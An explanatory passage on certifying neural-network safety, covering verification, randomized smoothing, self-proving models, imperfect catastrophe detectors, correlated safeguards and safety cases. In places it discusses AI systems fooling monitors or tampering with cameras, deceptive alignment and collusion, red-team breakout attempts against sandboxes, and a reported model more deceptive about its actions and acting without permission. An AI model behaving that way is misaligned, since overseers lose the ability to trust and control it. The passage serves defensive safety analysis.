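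The CVaR equals the highest average loss under any distribution that makes no input more than 1/a times as likely as it was originally. Minimising it with a = 0.01 therefore protects against every shift with a density ratio κ of up to 100, including unforeseen ones.

To protect in the same way against a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, a would have to be about one in a billion. Engineers would then need billions of examples for the worst fraction to contain even a few, and weighting can't emphasise failures that are missing from the dataset.

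Another difficulty is that large networks can fit their training data so closely that the loss is near zero on every example, which makes the loss on the worst 1% of examples almost the same as the average loss. Engineers sometimes minimise the loss on the worst group instead, such as the skin type on which a medical classifier does worst. This helps only with groups that somebody has labelled and that are common enough to appear in the data.

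### Bounding every input at once

A certified bound is a proven limit on a network's output over a whole set of inputs, so it covers the worst input even if nobody has found it. Interval propagation is the simplest way to calculate one. It starts with a lower and upper bound on each input value and calculates bounds on every neuron, layer by layer.

Take a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons:

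- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The network is safe if y is always positive. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so after the ReLU each neuron lies between 0 and 2. These ranges guarantee only that y is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, so the proof fails.

The network is in fact safe. For h₁ to reach 2, both inputs must be 1, and then h₂ is 0. Interval propagation doesn't account for the neurons sharing their inputs, so it allows a combination that can't occur. This is an extreme form of relaxed adversarial training, because the imaginary attacker may set each neuron separately. The error is always on the safe side, because if even this attacker can't make y negative, no real input can.

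Linear bounds keep track of the shared inputs. Between −2 and 2, the curve max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

because the x₂ terms cancel. So y is at least −0.5, which is better but not enough.

Branch and bound finishes the job by splitting the problem into cases:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so y is at least 0.5.
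- If x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2, so y is again at least 0.5.
- If both are positive, h₁ + h₂ is exactly 2x₁, which is at most 2, so y is at least 0.5.

The three cases cover every input, so y can never fall below 0.5. A network with k neurons that could each be on or off has up to 2^k cases. A verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) drops a case once a rough bound proves it, and splits only the remaining cases. It can still run out of time, and on some networks it must, because exact verification is NP-hard.

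According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), methods that track sets of possible values can give very poor results because they overestimate those sets, yet they work well in practice. This is partly because engineers can train a network to be easy to verify. In certified training, they replace the loss found by an attack with the highest loss that the interval bounds allow. The true worst-case loss lies between these two values, so some methods train on a mixture of them.

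### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool could prove the property, find an input that violates it, or give up. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bounds and branch and bound on graphics chips, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

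| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

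VGG-16 was the largest network, and the properties for it ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input numbers. It is about a seventh of the size of the language models that Chang and colleagues trained, which are themselves small. Architecture is also an obstacle. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but they multiply internal values together, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The undecided share for the vision transformers is partly by design, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the easiest cases and those where a standard attack succeeded.

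One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set of problems may not expose faulty verifiers, because it contains few known violations that could contradict a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Across the competition, the organisers recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers.

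The most complete guarantees are for networks with few inputs. The competition included small networks, with two to six inputs, that certify the safety of a control system. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems involving these networks for every state within fixed limits, but the image results cover only small neighbourhoods around particular pictures.

Certified training also costs accuracy. For some classifiers trained this way, Ladner and colleagues report accuracy on 10,000 ordinary test images and the share of those images for which the verifier could prove that no allowed change leads to a wrong answer:

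| Images and allowed change per number | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks reach more than 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network at 2/255, but nobody knows whether it is less robust. If every unfinished case were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

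Certified accuracy averages worst-case results over the test images. Engineers have to allow a margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way when applying it to new images from the same source. They can also run the verifier on each new image and have the system decline to answer when the proof fails.

### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to analyse the network's weights. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f, however large, because it needs only the classifier's answers. The system adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common answer:

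g(x) = the answer c that maximises P(f(x + noise) = c), with noise from N(0, σ²I).

Suppose the most common answer, A, has probability p, which is more than a half. Then the smoothed system g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

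The proof asks how far an attacker can lower the probability of A by moving the input. Consider all the noisy inputs to which f answers A. They carry probability p when the noise is centred on x. Moving the centre changes this probability by an amount that depends on the shape of the region, and a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, identifies the worst shape. It is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length d, the probability of A is therefore at least

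Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, A's share of the answers is at least 91% after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1. It can't fall to 50% until the move reaches 1.16, so A remains the majority answer until then. The proof requires no assumption about f.

Nobody can calculate p exactly, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies that bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.91 when σ = 0.5. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that confidence and noise level, and ten million would raise it only to 2.41.

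This is the rule of three again, with 6.9/n in place of 3/n, but it is much less of a limitation here because the system takes a majority vote. f only has to fail on fewer than half of the noisy copies, rather than on fewer than one in a billion. At the edge of the certified radius, the chance of a wrong answer from f may have risen from 1% to 50%.

Predictions of average behaviour fail to give worst-case guarantees largely because nobody knows how the inputs will change. In randomized smoothing the designer chooses the noise, so the overlap between the noise distributions around any two inputs is known exactly. The designer can also draw as many samples as needed, since they come from a random number generator rather than from future users. When 100,000 samples all agree, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999999% reduces the certified radius only from 1.91 to 1.77.

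The guarantee is that the answer won't change within the certified region, but the answer could be wrong throughout it. The certified distance is also small. A move of 1.16 spread evenly over 3,072 numbers changes each by about five brightness levels, and over the 150,528 numbers of a VGG-16 image, by less than one. If shifting a small photograph sideways by a pixel changes its numbers by 0.05 on average, it moves the photograph by at least 2.8, well outside the radius. More noise would widen the radius but reduce accuracy, because f would have to recognise noisier pictures. Certifying one input also takes up to 100,000 runs of the network, which is impractical for a large language model.

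### Certificates for language

The sentence classifiers in the competition are among the few text systems with certificates. They decide, for example, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a robot, or whether a message is a medical query. Researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn each version into a point in 30-dimensional space, and drew the smallest box around the points. The verifier checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found a violation in the other 662.

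A violation may be harmless, because most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. A proof may not cover an unusual rewording, which can land outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the points.

Smoothing can work on words if the random change hides words instead of adding noise. Suppose a safety filter reads a 100-word message many times, each time with a different 90 words hidden at random, and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces three of the words, there is a 73% chance that none of the ten visible words is among them, so the attacker can shift the vote by at most 27 percentage points. A filter that gives the right answer on more than 77% of the partly hidden copies is then certified against any three replacements. For six replacements it would need about 98%, and for seven no certificate of this kind is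 possible. Jailbreaks often add whole paragraphs, and few filters could judge a message well from a tenth of its words.

Some researchers have tried to certify the text that a model writes. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) draws on model checking, which proves properties of hardware and software by exploring their possible states. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is a language for claims such as "the chance of reaching a forbidden word within 20 steps is below 1%". A model's possible replies to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ replies of ten tokens, so any such method has to limit the search. Following only the five most likely tokens at each step leaves about ten million replies. But if those five tokens have a combined probability of 95% at each step, the omitted replies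 have a combined probability of about 40%, and rare failures are likely to be among them.

Attempts to verify language models from their weights are at an early stage. Ladner and Althoff's proofs about GPT-2 cover only one layer at a time. The competition report cites 2026 work by the developers of NeuralSAT, which came fourth, towards verifying large GPT models, which suggests that a certificate for a commercial chatbot is still far off.

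Faster verifiers would still need a formal specification of "harmful", and nobody has written one. An engineer can define a collision between aircraft in terms of distance and speed, but whether a paragraph about chemistry is harmful depends on what it says, who is reading it and what they already know. Certifying that the answer stays the same under small changes to the input is not a reliable substitute, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction, in which case the answer should change.

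Engineers could use a second network, a catastrophe detector, as the specification and try to prove that no input makes the first network produce an output that the detector flags. Since they would do this before release, the detector could be much slower and more thorough than a filter that has to check every reply. The verifier would have to analyse both networks together, which makes the proof harder. The detector's mistakes would also carry over to the proof, so any harmful output it missed would count as safe.

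## Placing the guarantee outside the network

Proving how a network behaves on every input is hard, but checking a single answer can be easy. Someone who can't factorise 8,633 can still confirm that it equals 89 × 97. If a separate program checks every answer and blocks those that don't pass, nobody needs to know which inputs make the network fail. Engineers can also surround a network with several imperfect safeguards, or limit what it can do.

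### Answers that come with proofs

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, propose training models to prove each answer to a verifier, a fairly simple program that people write by hand and analyse mathematically. The model receives an input x and gives an answer y. The verifier can question the model over several rounds before it accepts or rejects y. If F(x) is the correct answer, the verifier must meet two conditions:

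- Completeness: there is an honest prover that, for every x, always convinces the verifier of F(x).
- Soundness: for every x, every wrong answer y and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.

Both conditions cover every input, and both describe the verifier. The average comes in with a third quantity, verifiability, which describes the model:

verifiability = P(verifier accepts y), with x drawn from D and y from the model.

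A model with verifiability β answers correctly at least β − s of the time. If the inputs change after release, β may fall, and the model may fail to prove most of its answers. But the verifier still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so users lose a useful tool without trusting more false answers. This limit also holds for a deceptively aligned model, because soundness applies to every prover.

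A classic check on matrix multiplication shows how small s can be. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes about n² operations instead of the n³ of ordinary multiplication. If any entry of C is wrong, A(Br) and Cr differ with probability at least one half. Thirty independent tests bring s below one in a billion, while testing the model itself to that standard would take three billion queries. The verifier needs so few tests because it draws its own random numbers, as in randomized smoothing, and doesn't have to sample future inputs.

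### Training a model to prove its answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes two training methods. In one, transcript learning, engineers collect records of exchanges that the verifier accepted and train the model to reproduce them. Under idealised assumptions that real networks don't meet, the number of records needed grows with the square of the proof's length, so halving the length cuts the number by three quarters.

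In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and its weights change only when the verifier accepts. This method needs no transcripts, but it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so engineers can train the model with transcript learning first.

Amit and colleagues tested both on a transformer with 6.3 million parameters that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof that y is the greatest common divisor of x₁ and x₂ is a pair of whole numbers a and b with

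a·x₁ + b·x₂ = y.

The verifier checks that this equation holds and that y divides both numbers. Any common divisor of x₁ and x₂ also divides the left-hand side, which equals y, so none can be larger than y. For example, the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and one proof is 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. If the model claimed 9, no proof would exist, because every such combination is a multiple of 18. The soundness error s is therefore zero.

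| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the greatest common divisor. The models proved more answers than they could have by following only as many steps as they saw, so they learned more than those steps. Training with verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

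Even with the best training, the verifier would reject about 40 answers in a thousand, and about 26 of those would be right. Learning to write proofs also made the answers slightly less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using a fixed solver to choose the answer and requiring a separately trained prover to argue for it.

### Which tasks have verifiers

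In theory, any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory has an interactive proof of this kind, but the honest prover might need an infeasible amount of computing time. Theorists have found proofs that are efficient for both prover and verifier for narrower classes, such as problems that computers can solve quickly by working in parallel. In practice, good candidates include arithmetic and formal mathematics, where programs such as Lean check every step of a proof.

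Amit and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need a separately trained model for each task. Records of accepted proofs can also be hard to collect. One workaround is to choose a solution first and then build a problem to match it, but the model may then learn the habits of whoever built the problems.

As with certified bounds, a bigger obstacle for safety is that harm has no formal definition. Verifiers check only whether an answer is correct, so a correct answer to a dangerous question passes. If a task has many correct answers, as when many programs would do the same job, the verifier accepts even the worst of them.

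*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) replaces the handwritten verifier with a trained one, an approach that extends to tasks nobody can specify exactly. But a trained verifier doesn't automatically come with a soundness guarantee. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds only if the verifier can confirm valid answers and spot mistakes, and a language model may not be able to. If it doesn't understand the subject, thirty of its questions may all miss the same error, whereas thirty random tests of a matrix product each have a separate chance of finding one.

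### When the checker makes mistakes

A catastrophe detector is a checker without a proof of soundness. Let p be the true probability of a catastrophe, m the fraction of catastrophes that the detector misses, and f the fraction of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. It then flags an output with probability

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Every method that estimates failures with a detector, whether by sampling or from the network's weights, estimates r, the rate at which the detector raises an alarm, rather than p, the rate of actual catastrophes. With p = 10⁻⁹, a miss rate m = 20% and a false-alarm rate f = 10⁻⁶, r is almost exactly 10⁻⁶, and the detector raises 1,250 false alarms for every catastrophe it catches. Recovering p by subtracting the false alarms would require knowing f to within less than a tenth of a percent of its value.

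An engineer who only wants an upper limit can ignore f, because

p ≤ r/(1 − m).

False alarms make this limit higher than necessary but never wrong. A moderate miss rate also does little harm, since a detector that misses half of all catastrophes only doubles the limit, but a miss rate close to 100% is dangerous.

Training a model against a detector can raise the detector's miss rate, the share of harmful outputs it fails to catch. Suppose a model causes obvious harm once in a million outputs and subtle harm once in ten million, and the detector catches 99% of the obvious kind and none of the subtle kind. It misses about 10% of all harm. If engineers then train the model against the detector until obvious harm is a thousand times rarer, the rate of detected harm, r, also falls a thousandfold. But the total rate of harm, p, falls only by a factor of 11, and the detector now misses 99% of what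 remains. An engineer who estimated p from r using the old miss rate would underestimate it by a factor of about 90.

A measured miss rate is also an average over a collected set of harmful outputs. A model more capable than the detector might find one harmful output that the detector misses and produce it every time. The soundness condition rules this out because it separately limits the chance that the verifier accepts each wrong answer.

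The Alignment Research Center hopes that even a weak detector can help. It imagines an AI system that guards a diamond and could learn to fool the cameras. Even skilled tampering might be detectable one time in a trillion, so the Center suggests estimating the probability of detectable tampering and training the system to reduce it. Here m is 1 − 10⁻¹², and the formula gives p ≤ 10¹² × r. To show that p is below 10⁻⁹, researchers would need r below 10⁻²¹. They could never measure a rate that small by sampling, so they would have to calculate it from the network's structure. The detector's false alarm rate would also have to be below 10⁻²¹.

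Suppose engineers use a detector to filter outputs, one in a million of which is harmful. If the detector misses 1% of harmful outputs and blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, then in a billion outputs it would stop 990 harmful ones and let ten through. It would also block about a million harmless ones, so a person reviewing the blocked outputs would find about one harmful output in every thousand.

### Safeguards that fail together

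The figure of one in a million for three safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous outputs assumes that they fail independently. Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each safeguard's misses comes from a cause that defeats all of them at once. If each safeguard misses a fraction q, the chance that all three miss is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)³.

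With q = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 10⁻³ and the second is less than 10⁻⁶. The three safeguards together are then a thousand times weaker than the independent calculation suggests, and a fourth hardly helps:

| Misses with a shared cause | Three safeguards all miss | Four safeguards all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
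| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| All | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

Safeguards with no parts in common can still fail together if some outputs are hard for all of them. Suppose three safeguards each miss 90% of an unusual 1% of dangerous outputs and 0.1% of the rest, so that each misses about 1% overall. Even if they err independently on any given output, all three miss 0.9³, or 73%, of the unusual ones, which is 0.73% of all dangerous outputs. Engineers who know only each safeguard's average miss rate can't tell this case from one where all three miss only one dangerous output in a million.

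Testers can find large overlaps in the safeguards' misses by testing the safeguards together. If none of 3,000 dangerous outputs gets past all three, the joint miss rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take three million dangerous outputs, again with none getting past all three. Either result applies only to the kinds of dangerous output that the testers included.

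### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask which techniques for aligning AI systems would fail in the same conditions. They consider seven techniques:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, based on written rules
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system
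- debate, in which two systems argue before a judge
- representation engineering, which alters internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, the proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a system that only explains and predicts
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and trains a stronger system on the results

They judge each technique against seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to pay its cost. Capabilities may grow very far or in sudden jumps. Deceptive alignment may appear early in training, or AI systems may collude. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, may make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing one. Finally, good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. In this table, "x" marks a weakness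 and "?" an unclear case:

| Technique | Cost | Capability growth | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | | x | x | | x | x | x |
| AI feedback | | x | x | x | x | x | x |
| Weak-to-strong | | x | x | x | x | x | x |
| Debate | ? | x | | x | x | x | x |
| Representation engineering | | | x | | | | x |
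| Scientist AI | x | ? | | ? | | | |
| Iterated amplification | x | | | | | | x |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods are all vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, so a developer who used all three would still be exposed to those five. Dung and Mai find debate and representation engineering a more promising pair. In the table, the two techniques share only one weakness, bad generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI.

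These are judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory and uncertain. Their discussion is harsher than their table in places. For example, they write that the systems working on parts of a task in iterated amplification could deceive or collude. Two techniques that share a weakness may also not always fail together, since each may fail only some of the time. And developers may not be able to combine every pair. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, while today's developers mostly add alignment afterwards.

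### Limits on what a system can do

A limit on a system's actions doesn't depend on detecting anything. If the payment software lets an AI assistant refund at most $5,000 a day, the assistant can't lose more than that through refunds. A limit like this can turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one.

As with a list of approved actions, the guarantee covers only the route that the software controls. The assistant might still persuade an employee to issue a large refund. Tight limits also make a system less useful.

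OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It runs its models in sandboxes (isolated environments with few privileges), inside virtual machines, on a cluster cut off from the internet. To find gaps in these barriers, it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI says the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed why developers shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

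### Safety cases

Developers bring these pieces together in a safety case, an argument that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as a proof, a test result or a design document. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this kind of argument to safety-critical industries.

Splitting a safety claim into parts can greatly reduce the testing needed to support it. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one task in 100 million. Testing this directly would take about 300 million tasks without a failure. Instead, the developer could test the agent and its safeguards separately. If the agent attempts nothing dangerous in 300,000 tasks, the developer can be 95% confident that it makes such attempts in at most one task in 100,000. If the safeguards then catch all of 3,000 staged attempts,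 they together miss at most one in 1,000, with the same confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives one in 100 million, and both limits hold with at least 90% confidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the agent's real attempts would be no harder to catch than the staged ones, and neither set of tests supports that premise. The tests must also resemble real use. With a deceptively aligned agent, both premises could be false even if both sets of tests gave perfect results.

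Even if the limit is correct, an agent that performs ten million tasks a year could cause serious harm about once in ten years. Capping its permissions could reduce the damage. If no single failure can cost more than $10,000, the expected loss is at most $1,000 a year. This argument doesn't depend on the agent behaving in use as it did in the tests, so it can support the parts of the safety case where average-case evidence is weakest.

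Average-case results can undermine a safety case more easily than they can complete one. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking permission. A worse score on ordinary tests was enough to stop the release, though a better one wouldn't have shown that the model was safe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model failed during internal use in new ways that its pre-release evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

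In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, one stage of training. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and don't cover deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new levels of capability bring new and complex behaviour.

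IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case before training, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. thezvi doubted this would be enough but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. This order makes sense because no one can predict much about a half-trained model, but it means the evidence for alignment matters most when the model has the most opportunity to do harm.

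OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every developer should have to show adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, measured in nats.

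Scaling laws can forecast this number before a training run starts, so a developer could know roughly when it would need a new safety case. The number would determine only when the safety case is due, and the case itself would need other evidence. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.
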